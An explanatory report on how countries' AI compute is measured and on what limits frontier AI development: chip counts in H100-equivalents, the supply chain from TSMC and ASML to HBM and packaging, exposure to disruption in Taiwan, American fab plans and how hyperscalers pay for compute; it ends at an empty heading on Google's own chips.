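# Compute, chips and capital: what decides which countries can build frontier AI

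## What a frontier model requires and how a country's computing power is counted

Artificial intelligence products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models, which are very large collections of numbers that computers adjust over weeks of calculation until they predict text and other data well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. Few companies build them. Most are American, and most of the others are Chinese, in large part because the work takes so much computing power, or compute. Compute depends on advanced chips, the factories that make them, electricity, and the money to pay for everything. Some countries have far more of these than others. The United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China, the Gulf states are planning data centres on the scale of power stations, and much policy now relies on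 estimates of how much compute each country has.

### What a developer needs

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes a simplified recipe for building a model. A developer first builds a large computer, then uses it to "pretrain" a model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge, unsorted collection. The developer then applies further techniques to bring out particular abilities. Pretraining and these later techniques both count as training. Running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks is called inference.

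The large computer is a data centre full of AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common kind; Google designs its own, called TPUs, and China's Huawei sells the Ascend. Computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100. With its share of the server and the surrounding equipment, one H100 draws about 1,450 watts, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group whose data most public counts of compute rely on. So 100,000 of them need about 145 megawatts, and cooling and electrical losses add 10% to 70%. Newer chips are more efficient. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does the arithmetic of two and a half H100s, so the same amount of computing needs about 83 megawatts before cooling and electrical losses.

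*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that an H100 sells for more than $20,000, so 100,000 of them cost over $2 billion, excluding construction of the data center. Many developers rent instead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A frontier model also requires staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and monitoring training) and research. Chip counts include neither, which is one reason to be careful about judging a country's prospects by its hardware.

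### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips one by one is nearly useless, because they differ so much. An A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, does about a third of the arithmetic of an H100. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e: they take the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers and divide it by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it comes to 0.66 H100e. (The bits are the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers go faster and carry less precision. On 16-bit numbers an H100 manages about half its 8-bit speed, or roughly 10^15 operations per second.)

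A chip's usefulness depends on its memory speed as well as its peak arithmetic speed. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls, which require a licence for certain sales abroad, by cutting the chip's arithmetic speed but keeping its memory fast. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so the 1.5 million H20s that China probably bought add up to only 224,000 H100e. Yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, judges the H20 arguably better than a full H100 at inference.

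The links between chips also matter, because a large model runs across many chips. Epoch AI now publishes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both memory and these links. The world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year by this measure, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

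Software is harder to quantify. ChinaTalk calls the quality of Huawei's chips and their software an open question, and H100e overstates the computing power of any chip that falls short of its published speed. So the unit probably understates what China can do with its H20s and may overstate what it can do with its Ascends. People still use it because no better unit covers every chip.

### The arithmetic of a training run

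Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e and trains one model on them for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers. The chips never reach their peak speed for long, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and some of them fail. Take 40% of peak as the average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and so:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

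The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The cluster in the example would have needed 145 days for it. Other frontier models took less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a disclosure Anthropic made in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, with the later stages of training included. The same cluster would perform that many operations in 29 days. Some models may have used more, and one commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the stronger Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, which matches the example's figure. Outsiders' estimates for closed models are often rough. Epoch AI, for example, had to infer the compute behind the older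 Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores.

These numbers are below the long-run trend. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used fewer.

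The example run takes 216 million H100e-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour in 2024, and at those rates the run would cost $320 million to $540 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million to $175 million. Prices have changed since then, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are far smaller than what developers spend. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

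At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40% of peak performance, a fleet of that size can do about 1.5 × 10^28 operations in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations uses less than 1% of that.

Developers need computing power for experiments and inference as well as for final training runs. Before committing to a big run, researchers test designs, data and training methods on smaller models, and much of what they try fails. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to this kind of work rather than the final training runs of its released models, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. OpenAI also serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and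 development. A country could train a single model of the 10^26 class with a few tens of thousands of H100e, but it would need many times more to work out how to make that model good and then offer it to the public.

### Ways of counting

Nobody publishes a register of the world's AI chips. Analysts work from whatever traces the chips leave.

Sales provide the broadest evidence of how many chips exist. For Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, You and colleagues take the companies' reported revenue, divide it among products and then divide by the estimated price of each chip. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes, so they estimate the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon, they use satellite analysis of two large campuses of Trainium2 chips, in Indiana and Mississippi, and assume that these hold about half of all such chips. For Huawei, they combine outside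 analysts' figures, which for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The result is a world total with a wide margin of error, and it does not show which countries the chips ended up in.

Customs records do cover countries, but they have well-known gaps. According to AEI (the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds but makes roughly 10% and reports importing 3%, so about half of its consumption is missing from the records. Chips mostly cross borders inside finished goods, such as servers and phones, which customs officers file under other headings. Tracking AI chips therefore requires tracking servers and then adding whatever a country makes for itself. Mismatches between two countries' records can be informative. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while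 Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of those exports, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

To count computing power site by site, researchers gather satellite images, company statements and press reports about individual data centres, then estimate the number of chips in each from its power supply. This works well only where companies publicise their data centres. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that used Epoch AI's list of sites treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is so opaque.

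The computing power a developer uses can also be estimated from its electricity use or its spending. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. From that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million H100e. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.64 million. The same two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

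### How the Emirates came second

A more basic error is to treat the totals in a site list as compute that countries already hold. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking published in 2025 by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, put the United States first with 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. China came seventh with 400,000, behind France and India. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, repeated the figures as compute that the countries already hold.

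The ranking's total rules this out. Its ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, but The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI put the whole world's capacity at more than 15 million in January 2026, and ChinaTalk cites a later Epoch AI figure of 20 million. The Emirati entry is also inconsistent with TRG Datacenters' own chip count. TRG gave the country about 188,000 chips, so each one would have to do the work of 123 H100s, while a GB200 does the work of two and a half.

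The UAE's total is so high because TRG Datacenters counted sites that did not exist yet. It took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, which includes planned sites, clearly labelled, along with working ones. Two of the planned entries are in Abu Dhabi. One is a 5-gigawatt campus due in 2030, listed at 20 million H100e, and the other is the second phase of Stargate UAE, due in 2029 and listed at 2.5 million. Together they make up 22.5 million of the UAE's 23.1 million H100e. Neither entry has a number of chips, because Epoch AI estimated their compute from the announced power supply, so the UAE appears to have vast compute and hardly any chips. Epoch AI called these estimates very rough. The two entries also overlap, because Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus.

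Planned sites also raised the totals of countries further down the list. South Korea's total of 5.1 million H100e matches a single planned 3-gigawatt data centre, and planned sites account for about 7.1 million of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million. The American total probably includes a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100e, which Epoch AI had marked as unlikely. China's total was low because there is little public information about its future projects. The Federal Reserve, using the same source, put planned sites in a separate chart and left China out of it.

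### Why careful counts still disagree

Among counts that stick to real chips, the shares look like this:

| Count | Date | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Chips from the leading makers, by owner; no smuggled chips, no rented compute | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
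| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips by the country where they ended up, domestic production included | 72% | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | Chips in China by any route, plus rented foreign compute | not estimated | about 14% |

The American figure barely changes between rows, while China's nearly triples from the lowest to the highest, mostly because the rows use different definitions. The five companies are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the firms that own data centres on the largest scale. Some of their chips are abroad.

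The ownership estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly. ChinaTalk's itemised list can be used to rebuild that estimate and add what it omits. Legal purchases from abroad come to about 460,000 H100e and Huawei's chips to 700,000, together a little under 6% of the world total of roughly 20 million. Chips from smaller Chinese makers, such as Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, add 200,000 and bring the share to 7%. Smuggled chips add about 450,000 on ChinaTalk's estimate, or 660,000 on the median of Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which brings the share to 9% or 10%. This share covers all the chips physically in China, and it agrees with the customs estimate of about 10% in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, which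 ChinaTalk put at about a million H100e, bringing the total to 2.8 million, or 14%.

The close match between the two estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's own range is also wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone, 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put the compute inside China anywhere from about 8% to 15% of the world's. A day after the first article, ChinaTalk published a second one that started from the work Chinese AI systems have to do and also arrived at 2.8 million. That result depends on an assumption about how much of the hardware is in use. ChinaTalk calculated a need for about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are at work at any moment. It considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals between 5.6 million and 1.9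 million.

The 15% from May 2025 doesn't belong in this sequence. It is a share of the clusters researchers had found, so it depends on whether they found a larger part of the American clusters or of the Chinese ones. It is also old, and Epoch AI says the Chinese share has fallen over time. The customs estimates by year, reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, are consistent with that. They put the United States' share of new compute at 60% to 63% in 2022–24, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. New capacity now doubles every nine months, so recent purchases soon outweigh everything before them, and a share means very little without a date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025.

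### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

For most purposes, it matters whether a count of a country's computing power is based on where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. The chips depend on the laws and power grid of the country where they are located. Their owner decides who may rent them and at what price, and the user gets the model trained on them.

Even within the United States, the three counts differ for individual companies. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it. Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. The rest served Google's other products and its cloud customers, including DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. But these firms mostly rent from each other within the country, so the national total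 is nearly the same under all three counts.

The method of counting matters a lot for China. Johor, a Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has three data-centre sites whose tenants are probably Chinese and whose chips those tenants could not legally import. A customs count assigns this compute to Malaysia, a count by ownership assigns it to whichever company bought the chips, and a count by use assigns it to China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented foreign compute made up about a fifth of China's supply, and a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic had a year earlier.

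Rented compute is also easier to lose, so China's share can fall even if the chips in Johor stay where they are. In early November, after American officials had raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster's worth to Chinese companies.

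## The supply chain behind an Nvidia AI chip

The US government can decide who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia largely because an American company designs them with American software. Almost all manufacturing happens abroad. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it hires a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, and buys memory from specialists. Its Blackwell Ultra processor, on sale since 2025 as the B300, depends on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

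### Designing and printing the processor

The B300 contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, with 208 billion transistors between them. That is too many switches for engineers to place by hand, so they write code describing what the circuits should do. Design software then turns the code into a layout and checks that signals arrive on time. Three suppliers have about three-quarters of the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group.

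Nvidia sends the layout to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of the most advanced chips is above 90%, and Mint's *‘No more wafers’* names only Samsung and Intel as other producers.

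TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, washes part of the film away and etches the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The finest layers of an AI chip need extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it.

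To make this light, a nozzle inside the machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to heat it into a plasma that gives off EUV. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine steers it through the vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, and each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left (0.7^10). One of the reflections is off the mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for the layer. The remaining mirrors shrink that pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.

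ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV into a product, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology. ASML ships fewer than 50 EUV machines a year, at roughly $200 million or more each. It can't raise output just by hiring more people, because suppliers such as Zeiss have to expand too. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China, so Chinese foundries use older machines that work with deep ultraviolet light.

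Buying the machines doesn't make a company as good as TSMC. Samsung and Intel own them as well. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes chipmaking as the most precise kind of manufacturing, and a leading-edge wafer goes through something like a thousand steps. If each step ruined just one chip in a thousand, only 37% would survive all of them. A foundry gets its losses below that by making huge numbers of chips and correcting what goes wrong, and a newcomer without customers has little chance to do this. It also needs a great deal of money. A factory, or fab, for TSMC's newest generation, 2 nanometres, costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. (The nanometre figures are now names for generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

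### Stacking the memory and joining the parts

Ordinary memory is too slow for an AI chip because it sits some centimetres away on a circuit board, with few wires between it and the processor. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with copper, which gives each stack on a B300 more than a thousand data lines. The B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies, and each die holds 3 gigabytes, for a total of 288 gigabytes.

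To make a stack, the manufacturer grinds the dies thinner than a human hair, lines up their contacts and bonds them without letting them warp or trap too much heat. One bad layer can spoil the stack. If 99% of layers succeed, 89% of twelve-layer stacks work, but that falls to 69% if 97% of layers succeed. Three companies can make HBM stacks at scale. SK Hynix of South Korea had more than half of the market in 2025. Samsung and Micron, an American company that makes most of its HBM in Asia, shared most of the rest.

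The last step in making the chip is advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory stacks. TSMC's method is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary package. The B300's interposer has to be large because it holds eight memory stacks and two dies, each nearly filling the 26 by 33 millimetres that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The materials in the package expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can bend it and break connections. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they ruin working dies and memory.

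### From chip to server rack

Taiwanese companies, chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most of the world's AI servers, partly in factories in Mexico and the United States. They usually build whole racks. Nvidia's annual report for its 2026 fiscal year describes a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors, which handle the general computing. Based on the GB200's per-chip figures, such a rack can do about as much arithmetic as 180 H100s and draws around 150 kilowatts.

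Assembly is easier to expand than chipmaking. The assembler Quanta planned to at least double its capacity by the end of 2026, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Moving Strongly into an Uncertain 2026* (2025). But racks also need parts such as circuit boards and the lasers used in optical links. A manager at Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, said in 2026 that both were scarce, and Jacobs's *Broadcom sounds the alarm* adds that Taiwanese and Chinese board makers had reached their limits. China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

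Many racks that Nvidia records as sales to Taiwanese firms soon leave Taiwan. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from orders for American and European end customers.

### What limits output in 2026

The limit has moved over time. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025:

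| Component | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Nearly all in late 2024 and early 2025, then roughly 80–85% |
| HBM | Nearly all in the second half of 2025; Nvidia alone went from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% |
| Wafers of the 3- and 5-nanometre generations | About 11% in both years |

Packaging limited production around the start of 2025. TSMC then added packaging lines, and memory became the tighter limit. Wafers were less of a problem because AI companies could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. Almost no one else buys HBM memory or CoWoS packaging, so AI companies could get more of those only if suppliers built new factories.

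Memory demand rose because designers sold more chips and put more memory on each. Nvidia's H200 had 141 gigabytes, and the B300 has more than twice that. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Memory now makes up about two-thirds of component costs, up from half at the start of 2024.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory. A gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of laptop memory, so converting a production line to HBM removes far more ordinary memory than it adds HBM. In June 2026, Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* reported price rises across consumer electronics and warnings from server and network companies that they might not get enough memory for data centres. SK Hynix was quoting delivery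 dates as late as 2028. Two of the three memory makers had become worth more than $1 trillion each.

According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines in them. Samsung has been moving its big clients to three- to five-year contracts. Memory makers have reason to want such guarantees, because they built too much in past booms and lost heavily when prices fell, and a new fab takes years to finish. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* forecasts worldwide chip sales of $975 billion in 2026 but warns that the industry has bet almost everything on AI demand.

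Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Its component data stop at the end of 2025, and the other two components, wafers and packaging, have become scarcer since. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages of both in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares. Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %* relays supply-chain reports that the wait for CoWoS packaging has reached eight months and that the price may rise by up to 20%. On 4 December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, adds to demand for newer wafers because it moves from TSMC's 5-nanometre family to 3 nanometres.

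Some of this demand may not be real. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reported early in 2026 that Wei had said TSMC's most advanced capacity was a third of what customers wanted, and that the company had turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom. But customers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Wei has said that adding up their forecasts would exaggerate demand. The evidence for memory is stronger because buyers are offering their own money. So memory is probably still the firmest limit on output in 2026, with advanced wafers and packaging close behind.

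Supply is still growing fast. TSMC should be able to process about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Roughly 16 packages the size of a B300 fit on one wafer. If TSMC used all 130,000 wafers for such chips and none failed, it would make about 2 million chips a month, or 5 million H100e, which is a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Actual output depends on the mix of chips and the supply of memory.

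### If Taiwan's factories stopped

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea made almost all of it. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that in 2022 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most complex logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and the United States had none. Taiwan is in an earthquake zone, and China claims it as its territory and holds live-fire drills around it. Economists at the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, estimate that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%.

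In October 2026 Epoch AI modelled a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling, in which trade links between rival economies break. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The model traces chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output.

Suppose that a server maker spends 60 cents of every dollar on chips, and a cloud company spends 30 cents of every dollar on servers. The cloud company buys no chips directly, but 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 cents, of each dollar depends on them. Economists put all the direct shares into one large matrix, A, and count every further round of suppliers by adding its powers:

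total output needed = (I + A + A² + A³ + …) × final purchases = (I − A)⁻¹ × final purchases

Here I stands for the finished goods, A for their inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. A Taiwanese chip inside a server from Mexico therefore counts towards American dependence on Taiwan, a link that ordinary trade records would not show. Many older tables group chips with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer tables that list chips separately.

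China's higher exposure makes sense, because its factories assemble so much of the world's electronics and need foreign chips to do so. Bloomberg Economics also estimates a larger loss for China. It projects that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year and reduce GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026). China's percentage loss would be about 1.7 times that of the United States, but these estimates cover the whole war, not just the loss of chips.

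The precise figure of 2.7 is less certain. Input-output tables measure dependence by value, so they can understate the damage when a shortage of cheap chips delays a very expensive product. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy programme, recalls hearing during the pandemic of billion-dollar cruise ships that shipyards could not finish because they lacked $2,000 worth of chips. However, simple versions of the method assume that companies never change their suppliers or designs, which overstates the damage after the first months.

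A halt in Taiwanese chip production can also hurt a country's AI industry more than its wider economy. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC, so a halt would stop most of the growth in American compute, while Huawei could go on making some chips at Chinese foundries. The United States would keep the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and at that rate China would need many years to catch up. But American developers are planning for compute to keep multiplying, so a halt would disrupt their plans almost immediately.

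### What the United States can make itself

Congress set aside $39 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to subsidise chip factories, or fabs. That is little more than the price of one of TSMC's newest fabs, and TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. The programme's targets included at least two competitive clusters of leading-edge fabs in the United States. Kim says that it was never meant to end American dependence on Taiwan or China. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its first three fabs in Arizona. It planned to invest $65 billion there at the time and has since raised that to $265 billion.

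President Trump has put more weight on tariffs. In *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, Jacobs describes how the administration set a baseline tariff of 32% for Taiwan, left the rate for chips to negotiation and used the threat of higher duties to make Taiwanese companies invest more in America. It has also bought stakes in companies, including Intel. Tariffs may well have sped up TSMC's plans, although TSMC itself cites demand from American customers. Tariffs also make servers more expensive for AI developers, which slows the building of American data centres for as long as the servers' chips come from abroad. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) modelled chip tariffs of 10%, 25% and 50% and assumed that a 1% rise in the price of computing equipment reduces purchases by 1.15%.

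Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) gives the timetable for TSMC's first three fabs, and Jacobs, in *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US*, gives the date for a packaging plant that the American company Amkor is building nearby. With the other projects, the picture in December 2026 is this:

| Plant | What it is for | State |
|---|---|---|
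| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre chips | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Installing machines; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre chips and newer | Production due by the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | Leading-edge chips | Broke ground in March and December 2026 |
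| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Production due in early 2028 |
| Samsung, Texas | Two factories for about $45 billion; Tesla is the first big customer | Under construction in early 2026 |
| Intel, Arizona | Its own most advanced process, 18A | In production since late 2025, with an expansion planned |
| Intel, Ohio | A campus that could cost $100 billion | Years from production |

TSMC may also build a $22.6 billion fab in Texas, but it has told state officials that its decision depends on a property tax cut, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

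The first Arizona fab already makes Blackwell dies, but much of its capacity goes to other products. Apple expects it to make more than 100 million chips for its devices in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. The fab could in principle supply a large part of the wafers needed for AI chips, since the four big designers used only about 11% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. However, it cannot make the dies for Rubin, which need the 3-nanometre process of the second fab.

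Packaging is the larger gap. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so wafers from Arizona fly to Taiwan before they become working chips. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) put the American share of the world's packaging and testing capacity at under 3% by revenue. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Its method, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges and competes with TSMC's CoWoS, but Nvidia would have to redesign its packages to use it. As of December 2026, American factories could therefore finish almost none of Nvidia's leading AI chips without Taiwan.

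That could start to change in 2028, when Amkor's plant is due to open. TSMC plans two packaging plants of its own in Arizona but has published no construction timetable for its latest expansion. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, says that American factories made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips the country uses, and that new plants will raise this to 40% and then 50%. In 2025, before TSMC's latest expansion, ITIF projected that the United States could make nearly 30% of the world's most sophisticated chips by 2032 if companies built everything they had announced. Both forecasts depend on the plants opening on time, and they cover only chipmaking. Without enough packaging capacity, dies from those factories would still have to go to Asia.

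American plants would also still need foreign supplies. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Most HBM would still come from South Korea. Rubin uses HBM4, and SK Hynix buys the bottom die of each HBM4 stack from TSMC, so even a Rubin chip packaged in Arizona would probably contain silicon from Taiwan.

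## How Google and the other American hyperscalers pay for computing power

The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the AI chips that come out of this supply chain. Epoch AI puts their share of the world's AI compute at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares include older chips, so the five must have bought more than 71% of the compute added in between. They paid for most of it with profits from older businesses such as advertising, online services and software, but in 2026 those profits were no longer enough for some of them.

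### How advertising pays for chips

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports Search, YouTube and its advertising network as one segment, which made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Google Cloud, which rents computers and software to other companies, made another $11.1 billion. Google could pay for chips with its advertising earnings, while a start-up has to raise the money from investors before it has much revenue. Until recently, Google also had plenty left over. In the third quarter of 2025, its businesses brought in $48.4 billion in cash, and it spent only half of that on data centres and other equipment.

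Among the other hyperscalers, Meta gets its money almost entirely from advertising, and Microsoft from business software and cloud services. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, earned more than the company's better-known retail business in the same quarter, contributing $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating profit (Financial Express, *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion*, 2026).

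Size also helps them get scarce parts. A chip or memory supplier that can't serve everyone has good reason to favour customers who commit to huge orders years ahead. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, including for chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said Google would be among the first to offer Nvidia's Rubin chips and planned to buy Intersect, a supplier of data-centre and energy infrastructure.

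Lenders trust these companies. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter without pledging collateral. Microsoft's debt is cheaper to insure against default than that of any other large technology company, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, although the cost of this insurance has risen for much of the AI industry.

Renting out computers lowers the risk of building too many. If Google's researchers need fewer chips than planned, its cloud division can rent out the rest. Google puts frontier AI development first when allocating its TPUs, then balances its other products against outside customers, according to StatementDog's summary of Alphabet's July earnings call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Meta is the only one of the five without a major cloud business, so it has fewer ways to use spare capacity.

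This protects a company against its own forecasting mistakes. It would help much less if demand for AI fell everywhere, because every cloud company would then have empty data centres at once. Google has also taken on some of other companies' risk by promising up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for data centres and power equipment they own. It may have to pay if their tenants don't.

### Google's own chips

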